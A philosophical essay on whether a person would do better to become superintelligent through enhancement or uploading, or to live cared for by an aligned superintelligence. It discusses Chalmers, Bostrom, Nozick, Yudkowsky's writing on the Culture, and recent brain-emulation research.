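# Becoming Superintelligent Oneself or Being Served by a Superintelligence

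## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether machines might become one. Less has been written about what people should want for themselves if that happens and the machines treat them well. People could stay much as they are now and live under the machines' care, with better health and far better help. Or they could change themselves until they were superintelligent too.

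Suppose that Joan, a 52-year-old land surveyor, can choose between two futures. In the first, a superintelligence looks after her for as long as she cares to live. It cures her arthritis, houses her, and answers any question at a level she can follow. In the second, she goes through a series of changes, first to her brain and later perhaps to whatever her mind runs on, until she can think anything the superintelligence can think. Much writing about AI concerns whether anyone could ever make the first offer honestly. Here we assume that both offers are honest and that nobody is rushing her.

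In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) recast this as an argument with numbered premises and set a demanding standard for superintelligence. It should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. By this standard, Joan's second offer goes well beyond a better memory and faster arithmetic.

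An AI is aligned when it reliably pursues what the people it serves want or what is good for them. These two aims can differ. If Joan wants to spend ten years watching television, an AI that follows her wishes will treat her differently from one that pursues what is good for her.

Enhancement is a technical change that raises a person's capacities, here mainly intellectual ones. Enough enhancement would produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a posthuman, a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. An upload is a person's mind running on a computer after someone has copied the brain's structure in enough detail. Chalmers describes several ways to make one. Technicians might freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model of neural behaviour. Or tiny devices might each attach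 to a single neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, until no original neurons remained. A third method would scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it without harming it, though Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. Joan's second future would probably involve one of these methods, because Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will eventually have to give up their biological brains entirely.

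### Four places for people

Chalmers identifies four options for people in a world with superintelligent machines. They could go extinct. They could live in isolation, with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side has withdrawn into a virtual world. They could live alongside the machines as inferiors. Or they could become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration.

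Extinction needs no discussion, and Chalmers thinks many people would also find isolation unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism, blind to progress elsewhere. In Joan's case, both options can also be set aside because alignment rules out extinction, and a community can live apart from superintelligences only as long as they respect the boundary. Isolation would therefore mean living under their protection while refusing most of their help.

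Of the two remaining options, inferiority and integration, Chalmers prefers integration for two reasons. The machines would almost certainly run far faster than people, so a shared world might not work, and living as inferiors could "greatly diminish the significance of our lives". He allows that inferiority might look better if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he still thinks it much preferable to be their peer.

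The point about speed seems weak if the superintelligence is a willing servant. A machine that thinks a million times faster than Joan can wait for her to finish a sentence, as a computer now waits for a keystroke. So the argument rests mainly on the point about significance, which Chalmers makes in half a sentence. He does not explain there what significance is or why a gap in ability should reduce it. A child of ordinary talent with brilliant and loving parents does not obviously lead a less significant life. Much of the dispute between the two positions consists of attempts to supply the missing explanation or to show that there is none.

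### What a greater mind is for

Some people want an ability for the results it brings. Joan, for example, would like to know more medicine because her brother has Parkinson's disease. A servant with medical skill would serve this purpose as well as having the skill herself, and a superintelligent servant would serve it much better, because it could start working on a cure today, while Joan would first have to become more intelligent.

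But suppose she wants to understand a proof, or to hear what trained musicians hear in a late Beethoven quartet. The machine can understand these things and explain as much as she can take in, but it can't understand them for her. Past a certain point, no servant can give her that understanding without changing her.

Both futures supply cures, wealth and long life, so the case for becoming a greater mind must rest on capacities worth having for their own sake. One motive doesn't fit this neatly. Joan might want a mind equal to the machine's so that she doesn't depend on its goodwill. She would then want the capacity for the security it brings, but the servant cannot provide that security because the servant is what she wants to be protected from.

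Whether any capacity is worth having for its own sake depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing ultimately good for anyone and pain the only thing ultimately bad, so they will ask Joan which future feels better. If the machine can keep her as happy as a human brain allows, the first offer is hard to beat unless a larger mind can feel more pleasure or better kinds of it, which is possible but which no one can yet check.

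On a desire theory, Joan's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the usual version, this means that what she wants comes about, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. Which option is better for her therefore depends on exactly what she wants. The servant can find the proof for her if she just wants it found, but not if she wants to find it herself. Enhancement would also change her desires, so a desire theorist has to say whether the desires that count are those of the Joan who chooses or those of the mind that results.

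Perfectionism, an objective theory, holds that a life goes well by developing and using valuable capacities, whatever the person feels or wants. Of the three views, it gives the most support to the second future, since Joan develops nothing when the servant exercises its abilities for her. But this support depends on which capacities count. A survey chapter also titled *Well-Being* describes perfectionism as the view that a life goes well by developing *human* capacities. On that reading, the theory gives Joan no clear reason to acquire capacities that no human has ever had, and acquiring them might mean abandoning the nature she was supposed to perfect.

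### Whether Joan would be there to enjoy it

The second future is good for Joan only if the mind at the end of it is hers. Numerical identity is the relation of being one and the same individual at two times, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether they will survive something. It is different from similarity. Joan looks nothing like the girl in a school photograph of herself at seven, but she is the same person. Two prints of that photograph are still two objects, even if they are exactly alike.

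Joan has few direct mental links to the girl in the photograph. She remembers the playground and a broken tooth, and she is still stubborn, but nearly everything the girl feared or planned is gone. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits, and it comes in degrees. It is very strong between Joan today and Joan yesterday, as it was between each earlier day and the one before, back to the day of the photograph. Psychological continuity is this unbroken chain of overlapping connections. It joins Joan to the girl even though they share few direct links.

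In ordinary life these relations occur together consistently enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. With enhancement or uploading, some could hold without the others. A slow enough enhancement might keep the chain unbroken yet end in a mind that shares less with Joan than she shares with the girl. If a scan left her unharmed, the upload would have all her memories and traits while Joan herself was still sitting in the chair, and it is hard to see how both could be her.

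Chalmers adds that an upload's identity matters only if the upload is conscious. Some philosophers think that consciousness is essentially biological, so no upload could be conscious. Functionalists, with whom Chalmers sides, think that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. He points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could. If the biological view is right, nobody would be left to benefit after uploading. Joan could then enhance only her living brain, which Chalmers thinks would probably never catch up with the machines.

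### How far the technology has got

As of December 2026, being served by a superintelligence is nearer than becoming one. AI systems already solve some research problems that experts had tried and failed to solve. Researchers have emulated the brains of only very small animals, and only partially.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot that talks like Joan is therefore not an upload of her. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory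 or report that it had none.

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map of a nervous system, which covers a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of single synapses by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

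A wiring map alone is not enough to simulate a nervous system. It records how many connections join one neuron to another but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In November 2026 Muñoz Arias, in *The cyborg fly*, tested what wiring alone can do by running two whole-nervous-system maps, one from a female fly and one from a male, inside simulated bodies. Sugar made both flies extend the proboscis. A leg pushed back when pushed, and in the male a looming disc activated the neurons that trigger escape. But neither fly could hold itself upright, coordinate six legs to walk, or stay stable in the air without controllers that the experimenter had built.

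A month earlier, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues had reported a more impressive result in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Their untrained simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, compared with 18% when they scrambled its wiring. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the navigation loop and traced its success to a hand-written steering rule that took a single number from the network. Michael Andregg, who runs Eon Systems, has nonetheless announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". One reply is titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, which seems fair, and Mineault reaches the same conclusion.

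This lag affects the choice. Chalmers left open whether enhanced humans would be the first superintelligences, or whether machines would come first and then enhance people. The second now looks much more likely. If all goes well, Joan would then be living with the servant long before anyone could make her its equal, and the servant would probably design and carry out the enhancement.

### Where the positions part

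Some philosophers would advise Joan to grow, because they think the best things a mind can do or feel are beyond human capacity. Others would give similar advice because they think a person loses something when a greater mind acts for her, however well it acts. Opponents of both views think that good service is enough, and that Joan has a life worth improving and doesn't need to trade it for another kind. Advocates of merger would reject the choice and join her mind to AI so closely that the two think as one system.

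Anyone who advises growth has to show that the mind at the end is still Joan and still cares about what she cares about now, or explain why this does not matter. Growing slowly might help preserve both, or might only hide the loss. Joan may also be unable to choose rationally, because she cannot know beforehand what the outcome is like from the inside and because it will change what she values. Anyone who advises service has to explain how Joan could consent to what a mind far above her own does on her behalf, and how she could tell whether it was serving her well. Both sides have to explain what purpose she would have, since a person who can have anything by asking, or become anything without effort, may find nothing left to do.

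## The case for growing into a greater mind

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) gives the most developed argument for taking Joan's second offer. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. These claims are separate because a life can be good even if changing to it would not be good for a particular person. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards, but it still might not be good for Bloggs to turn into Haydn, because Bloggs might not survive the change.

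Both of Bostrom's theses are modest. He accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. He claims only that for most people now alive, there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He means that posthuman capacities would normally make a life better, much as money normally does, even though some people have been murdered for theirs. He also assumes a whole society of posthumans, as well suited to its members as ours is to us, rather than a single posthuman living without peers.

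Bostrom sorts objections to becoming posthuman into five levels. The level 0 objection is that nobody can create posthumans. Level 1 objections are that trying would be too risky, expensive or distracting, and level 2 objections are that success would be bad for society, for instance by widening inequality. Critics at level 3 think posthuman lives would be worse than human ones. Critics at level 4 may concede that posthuman lives are better, but they deny that we could benefit by becoming posthuman. He answers only the objections at levels 3 and 4. That suits Joan's case, since the superintelligence can deal with most of the practical obstacles.

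### Three capacities

Bostrom lists three central capacities, any one of which could make someone posthuman. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

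He imagines the change starting small. A bad knee heals, difficult books begin to make sense, and someone who used to watch television for four hours a day takes up the saxophone. By the age of 170, the same person listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, has invented new art forms, and speaks a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have.

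*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) presents the same hope as a letter to humanity from one of its possible futures. The letter-writer urges three transformations, one for each capacity: securing life against ageing and death, expanding cognition, and raising well-being. The writer values mind as a means, because people without insight will lose their way, and as an end, because utopia has to exist in somebody's awareness. Only mind's value as an end gives Joan a reason to change herself.

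The blog In the Medieval Middle (2007) objected that the letter-writer had lost nearly everything we associate with being human, including mortality and limits to understanding. In the essay, Bostrom replies to a similar worry by pointing out that a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited. That seems right, at least about understanding. A mind as far above Joan's as hers is above a mouse's would still come across things it could not work out.

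Bostrom's definition requires only one posthuman capacity. If the superintelligence cures ageing and keeps Joan vigorous for 300 years, she will have a posthuman healthspan even if she gets no cleverer, so she would be posthuman under either offer. The two futures differ in cognition and emotion, and his evidence is weaker for those than for healthspan.

### Asking those who already have more

Much of that evidence comes from people who already have more of a capacity than most. Bostrom compares this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's view that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Many people, if asked how long they would like to live, name an age between 85 and 90. But a healthy 90-year-old usually wants another year, and she is better placed to judge what that year would be worth than she was at 20. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about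 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve.

Bostrom also cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Later in the same survey, 64% said that living to 100 would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly, and avoid alcohol, smoking and stress. It is strange that more people wanted a long life when it came with restrictions. Bostrom suggests that people answered the first question as they thought they ought to, while the second felt more like a practical choice. Another possible explanation is that people were asked to answer the first question from their own expectations of old age, which many picture as years of illness, while the second described habits that might keep a person well. On either explanation, we shouldn't put much weight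 on people saying they want a short life. But the survey is also poor evidence that anyone wants to live far beyond the human maximum, since a few people already reach 100.

For cognition, Bostrom relies on what he calls anecdotal evidence and personal observation. Musically gifted people seem to work harder at improving their musicianship than people without an ear for music, and he suspects they would do so even in solitary confinement, with no hope of fame or money. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but extra ability doesn't seem to mean less to people who already have a lot. He argues that it would be strange if more ability were worth having right up to the top of the present human range but not beyond it.

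Bostrom himself notes that the gifted may have become gifted because they cared so much about music to begin with, in which case their enthusiasm reflects a taste they already had rather than better knowledge. Their testimony also supports a step just beyond the human range much better than it supports superintelligence. A fine violinist who would like to play a little better knows what she is asking for, but she has never known a mind that would find her whole repertoire childish. Bostrom does not claim to have a proof. The best judges we have are neither perfectly rational nor fully informed, and he grants that they might change their minds if they knew more.

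Many able-bodied people think that life as a paraplegic would not be worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find that it is. Bostrom uses this example to show that people judge a condition best from inside it, but it can also be used against him, because it shows that people with greater capacities can badly underrate lives with fewer. Posthumans who pitied Joan for living under the superintelligence's care might be making the same mistake, though any who had once been human would at least remember being human.

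Bostrom has no such judges for emotions, so he offers an analogy. A young child cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be in the same position with emotions that no human brain can produce.

### The tribe in the valley

Bostrom's most general argument follows from the thought that we may not know what we are missing. A posthuman could think more thoughts than a human, feel more kinds of emotion, and lead many more kinds of life, so Bostrom doubts that the small range open to humans already contains all the best ways to live. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and returns with reports of plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Even before exploring, the tribe could reasonably expect such a large area to contain resources of enormous value.

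The earlier *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) draws the possibilities as nested regions, with the lives open to animals inside those open to humans, and these inside a much larger posthuman region. If the regions are nested, the best posthuman life must be at least as good as the best human life, because adding options can't lower the value of the best one. But Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman life as one that includes at least one posthuman capacity. No human life does, so human lives fall outside the posthuman region. Some human goods may also be unavailable to greater minds. Joan might finally understand a proof after struggling with it for six years, and a mind that sees the proof at a glance cannot have that experience. Without nesting, the size of the posthuman region makes it likely that some lives there are exceptionally good, but doesn't guarantee it.

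The size of the larger region makes exceptionally bad lives likely too. A mind with new capacities for joy may also have new capacities for misery, and a longer life leaves room for more of both. If Joan landed in the region at random, its size would give her no reason to expect an improvement. She needs a way to identify the good lives and a route to them that she can survive. The tribe is better off in both respects, because the sage has seen the lakes and scouts can turn back if they reach a desert. Bostrom recommends exploring carefully and in small steps, and accepts that some ways of living might be closed to us because nothing that lived that way could still be us.

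The superintelligence could be Joan's sage. It might understand posthuman lives well enough to steer her away from the terrible ones, making the search much safer. But the tribe hopes to find natural resources, and other people can carry timber and ore back to the valley while the tribe stays at home. The superintelligence can likewise bring Joan cures and inventions. The valley story therefore supports her growth only for the sake of goods that nobody can bring back to her.

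Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects to any appeal to goods we cannot imagine. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still decide to do it for reasons they understand: it is safe, it looks fun, and they like the idea of flying. He argues that nobody has such reasons for choosing a life beyond human imagination, and that unknowns cannot be reasons. His main target is the project of redirecting the evolution of the whole species, but this objection also applies to Joan, unlike his difficulties with adding up benefits across a population.

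Bostrom has a partial answer, based on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for Joan if she would want to want it, were she perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Posthuman goods could then be among her values already, even though she cannot yet appreciate them. This answers the objection that such goods must be alien to her, but it doesn't help her find out which they are, or whether there are any. Vaccari's conclusion still seems too strong. People often try things because they don't know what they will find, and this is reasonable when the first steps risk little and they can turn back. But the first steps toward becoming superintelligent may be risky and impossible to reverse.

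### Clovers and rhododendrons

Some critics at level 4 think that what is good for a being depends on its kind. It would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, since a healthy clover thrives just as much as a healthy rhododendron. Similarly, it might be good for posthumans to be posthuman but not good for any human to become one.

Bostrom thinks part of this objection is about identity, since the clover would presumably cease to exist. He deals with that separately, by listing seven conditions that would help a person survive the change and by comparing it with a child's growing up. He answers the rest of the objection by distinguishing people from plants. We say a clover "could use" some water in roughly the sense that a clock needs winding. Joan has interests in a literal sense, and they depend partly on what she cares about or would care about in other circumstances.

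Her present roles also don't settle what she should become. As a surveyor she ought to measure accurately, but it doesn't follow that she ought to remain a surveyor. Likewise, as a human she has reason to sleep, but that is no reason to refuse a change that would remove her need for it.

A critic might say instead that human nature has a purpose, which Joan would betray by leaving it behind. Bostrom replies that if the purpose is to spread one's genes, an ideal life for a modern man might consist of donating as much sperm as possible, and he knows of no moral philosopher who believes that. If the purpose is to develop and use reason, as a tradition going back to Aristotle holds, a posthuman could fulfil it at least as well as we can, and Joan would have a reason to grow. He adds that human nature contains much that is bad, so being part of human nature doesn't make something good.

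These replies work against the claim that a human could never gain by becoming posthuman. They are less effective against the milder view that, just as a clover is not a failed rhododendron, Joan's human life might be a complete success of its kind even if a richer kind exists.

### The reversal test

Some resistance to enhancement may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives evidence that this bias is common. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

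Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias that works for any continuous quantity, such as intelligence. If someone thinks that raising it would have bad consequences, we ask whether lowering it would have good ones. Most people will say no. They are then claiming that our present intelligence is at a local optimum, like a hilltop from which a small step in either direction leads down. Few points on a landscape are hilltops, so they need to explain why our present intelligence is at one. If they can't, we should suspect bias.

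Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons for keeping human intelligence at its present level. First, evolution might already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, at a time when larger brains used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous. Second, the change might be too burdensome, though they reply that people would bear the burden once and keep the benefits. Third, greater intelligence may bring unknown risks, but it may also bring unknown gains. A tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen music or literature. Fourth, perhaps we ought to benefit the people who exist rather than replace them with different people. Bostrom and Ord find this objection weak against small enhancements and more troubling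 for very large ones.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to clear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the result is good then, it would have been good to take the therapy even without the poison. Some enhancements fail the test, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.

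The story can also help Joan find out what she wants intelligence for. Suppose the poison is about to dull her mind, and the superintelligence offers to make up every practical loss by doing the extra thinking for her. If she would still rather have the therapy, she values her intelligence for more than its results. Her preference might only reflect attachment to abilities she has built her life around. But if the poison later cleared and left her sharper than before, it is hard to believe she would ask for another dose.

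In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less conclusive for larger changes. A small increase in intelligence probably won't pass a point beyond which more is worse, but a very large one may well do so, and the increase from Joan's mind to a superintelligence is extremely large. The test therefore gives her a good reason to become somewhat cleverer and a much weaker one to continue until she equals the machine. She could apply it again at every stage, but she cannot tell in advance where the answer might change.

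### Growth as an ideal

Perfectionists value developing one's capacities for its own sake, so they have a reason to keep going that doesn't depend on such a test. Even those who count only human capacities would include reasoning, and becoming much better at it seems to develop that capacity further. Bostrom presents enhancement as a way to go further than Plato, Aristotle and Nietzsche, who had to rely on means such as education, contemplation and moral self-scrutiny. According to IAI's short profile *Mark Alan Walker*, the philosopher argues that people have a responsibility to perfect themselves in morality and virtue.

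In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, Walker suggests creating philosophers as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, perhaps by engineering a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, compared with our 1,300. Traditional philosophers sought a final theory of everything, which may be too difficult for human minds. Walker's proposal is an alternative to lowering philosophy's aims, as some later philosophers have suggested.

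He gives a good reason to think that such beings might know things we never could. When people can state a hypothesis but can't tell whether it is true, better evidence may help. But the true theory might be too complex for any human to think of, and then no amount of evidence would be enough. No chimpanzee will ever understand Gödel's incompleteness proof, and some truths may be similarly beyond us.

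If so, some of the best understanding is beyond Joan however long she studies. But Walker writes mostly about creating greater minds, which he calls our "transcendent children". He leaves open whether anyone ought to create them. If it matters only that somebody completes philosophy, the superintelligence can do it while Joan gets on with her life. His argument supports her growth only if it matters that she herself understands the answer.

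The same difficulty affects the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's principle of "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) argues that happiness alone is not enough, because the happiest possible universe might be a single endless wave of pleasure with no thought or life in it. He therefore adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He adds choice because happiness and growth alone would still permit someone to painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones.

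Under this principle Joan may choose to stagnate, within limits. When two beings' choices conflict, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice will bring more happiness and growth to the universe as a whole. He considers a rule that would always put choice first, but sees it as a drawback that minds could then choose never to grow. His definition of growth is also very broad. It would include a tax code becoming more complex every year, which few people would call an ideal. And since he counts patterns anywhere in the universe, a superintelligence could produce nearly all the growth he wants while Joan stayed as she was.

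### Whether an ordinary life falls short

Even if Joan would gain a great deal by growing, she might still live well without it. Bostrom concludes that some posthuman lives would be extremely worthwhile and that it could be good for most people to become posthuman. But flourishing means meeting some standard, and a life can meet that standard even when better lives exist. For example, Haydn may have had a better life than a contented village organist who also flourished.

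Advocates of enhancement often sound as if they want to make a stronger claim. The letter-writer in Bostrom's utopia calls life there "the kind of life that yours should have been." Levin (2024), a critic of the movement, reads Bostrom, Walker and the philosopher John Harris in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* as calling for what would in effect be a higher species. Bostrom's 2008 essay comes closest to this when it says that if people usually grew into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we do when a child fails to develop adult abilities.

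If the child is unfortunate because growing up is the usual path, Joan is not, since she has already followed that path to its end. If the child is unfortunate because of the goods it misses, then so is everyone who has ever lived, including Haydn. An advocate of growth could accept this, since losing a child was common for most of history and no less terrible for that. But those parents knew what they had lost. Joan at 200, in good health, with her brother cured and more to do than she has time for, might not feel that anything was missing. To show that she was nevertheless badly off, an advocate would have to find something wrong with being served, not just describe a better life.

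## The case that people lose something when a greater mind acts for them

One possible objection to being served is that Joan would no longer be living her own life. The objection concerns agency, a person's power to shape what happens through her own choices and efforts, which Joan could lose without becoming any less clever. It would therefore hold even if high intelligence had no value in itself.

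Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) is the best-known version of this complaint. It imagines a tank in which electrodes make people think and feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they believe the experiences are real. Nozick thinks we would refuse to spend our lives there because we want to actually do things and to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years has no character traits such as courage or cruelty.

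Nozick then imagines two better machines. A transformation machine would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, while leaving us ourselves. A result machine would produce in the world any result that we would have produced. A woman who used both would be brave and witty, and real readers would own copies of the novel she would have written. Nozick is still disturbed by all these machines, most of all by "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

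Under Joan's first offer, her brother really recovers and her house really stands, so the superintelligence is closer to Nozick's result machine than to his experience machine. If it also carries out her enhancement under the second offer, it is a transformation machine too. Nozick's complaint therefore counts against both futures. It counts less against the second, mainly because a transformation can end, and Joan could then act for herself.

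The result machine produces only what its user would have produced. A servant takes something from Joan when it draws a map she would have drawn, but not when it cures Parkinson's disease, which she was never going to cure.

### Surveys about the tank

Philosophers long treated people's refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine as decisive against hedonism. The studies described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* make that refusal seem less firm. In a 2014 study by Weijers, 84% of participants rejected the machine. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% would accept a machine but 53% would accept an experience pill, which changes how people feel without hiding the world from them. Some people who refuse the machine may therefore object to losing contact with the world rather than to unearned pleasure, though a pill is also more familiar than an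 experience machine.

When De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already connected to an experience machine, only 13% chose to leave for reality. This looks like status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and 55% chose pleasure over reality.

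These results weaken Nozick's case against hedonism more than his complaint about agency. In the studies, people weighed pleasure against contact with reality, which Joan keeps under either offer. But the results still give a reason to distrust first reactions to being served. People today may recoil from it because it is unfamiliar, just as people born into it may defend it because it is all they know.

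### Help that makes effort pointless

A person served by a superintelligence might lack what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls living by one's own strength. He means steering one's own future, imperfectly, but with some grasp of how one's actions lead to their consequences. His *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways strong help can undermine this. The help may be so effective that the outcome no longer depends on what the person chooses. Or she may trust it so completely that she stops trying, as some children with large trust funds do.

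He illustrates the first problem with an example about money. Suppose a superintelligence wants Joan to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will earn $999,750. It gives her $250 and leaves. She seems to have earned 99.975% of the total herself. But if it had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. As long as it predicts her correctly, she ends up with $1,000,000 or her own earnings, whichever is larger, so nothing she earns below a million changes her total.

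Now suppose the machine gives Joan $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do. Every dollar she earns still adds to what she ends up with. This machine gives her 4,000 times as much as the first and interferes less with her life, so the amount of help is a poor measure of how much agency she loses. The kind of help that takes agency away is a guarantee that things will turn out well, which a servant that pursued Joan's good would be inclined to give her.

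The machine could hide the guarantee so that she kept trying. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do, which is also why Nozick rejects the tank. He would have the superintelligence improve the rules of the world and then stay out of it. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, and they could use better rules in the same way if those rules were stable and simple enough to understand. One commenter doubted that they could be, because rules that reliably improved people's lives might have to be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. People would then be living under a mind they could not understand again.

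Yudkowsky doesn't want people to do everything for themselves. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. His view therefore allows Joan's brother to have his treatment.

### The people of the Culture

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, artificial superintelligences called Minds care for a whole civilisation, the Culture. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and the Minds can supply almost anything they ask for. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the Culture cannot satisfy one desire from within, the urge not to feel useless. Its citizens satisfy it by doing good works through an organisation called Contact, which studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good.

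In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that good works cannot satisfy the Culture's humans, who "need to be needed". The Minds do not need the humans and could do the work better and faster, so the humans take part only because the Minds let them. He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch he could have defeated without them. Good works also run out once nobody is left to rescue. The Culture also has elaborate games, but Yudkowsky thinks they lack lasting consequences.

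He asks his readers to imagine having the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds above them, and expects many to prefer it. He thinks the Culture's people should grow into Minds themselves over time, at a pace that suits a good life. He also wants the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience, if possible, because creating a new kind of sentient mind cannot be undone, and such a mind might replace people as the main characters in their own story. With a non-sentient helper, people could grow up first and then decide what other minds should exist.

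It isn't clear that a helper without feelings would leave people any more useful. A satellite receiver that locates a boundary to the centimetre has no feelings, but it replaces much of the skill that Joan learned as a young surveyor. If she minds that nobody needs her measurements, the receiver's lack of feelings won't comfort her. Non-sentience helps with a different worry, that another sentient being will inherit the future. To make people useful again, the helper would also have to hold back, and Yudkowsky does add that superintelligences should stay out of the areas where human-level people are trying to make something of their lives.

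### The first to ascend

One of his commenters, Zubon, saw a difficulty in the plan for people to grow: among six billion people, somebody will want to ascend at once. Even if the helper allows everyone only the pace that suits them, that pace will be very fast for someone. That person will then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as an AI would have done.

Yudkowsky replied that time need not run at the same rate for everyone. A single governing system could isolate those who grow too fast, or slow their experience of time so that nobody pulled ahead as measured by an outside clock. Another commenter objected that people care a great deal about how fast they run, and that society would split into groups unable to talk to one another. The governing system would also have to be strong enough to control how fast minds far above the human level run, which would make it the most powerful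 thing in the world. That may be acceptable if it does nothing else, but people would still depend on a more powerful system to keep others from overshadowing them.

Yudkowsky could say that being surpassed by a former neighbour is different, because the story would still be humanity's. How much comfort people take from that probably depends on who the neighbour is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, fears that people in a society like the Culture would live as pets, and would prefer that they merge with AI.

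Another commenter thought the Minds were necessary for protection, and argued that civilisations have fallen because some people wanted power and glory, and that human nature would produce more such people. This is a good argument for a guardian but a weaker one for a servant, because a Mind could protect people without doing their creative work for them. But the guardian would have to remain stronger than anyone it might need to stop, even as people became more capable. They would therefore always have a stronger mind above them, unless they became safe enough to do without it.

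A third critic accused Yudkowsky of treating every task as if it mattered for its own sake. The critic pointed out that when a tap breaks, we call a plumber without worrying about our self-reliance. That is true, but Joan loses nothing by calling a plumber partly because he may one day need her to survey his land, and because she can still spend most of her day on work she cares about. A superintelligence doesn't need her to survey anything, and it can also take over the work she cares about.

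### Mathematicians in 2026

Machines have already taken over much of the work that research mathematicians love. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark was harming their subject. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been publicly hopeful about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

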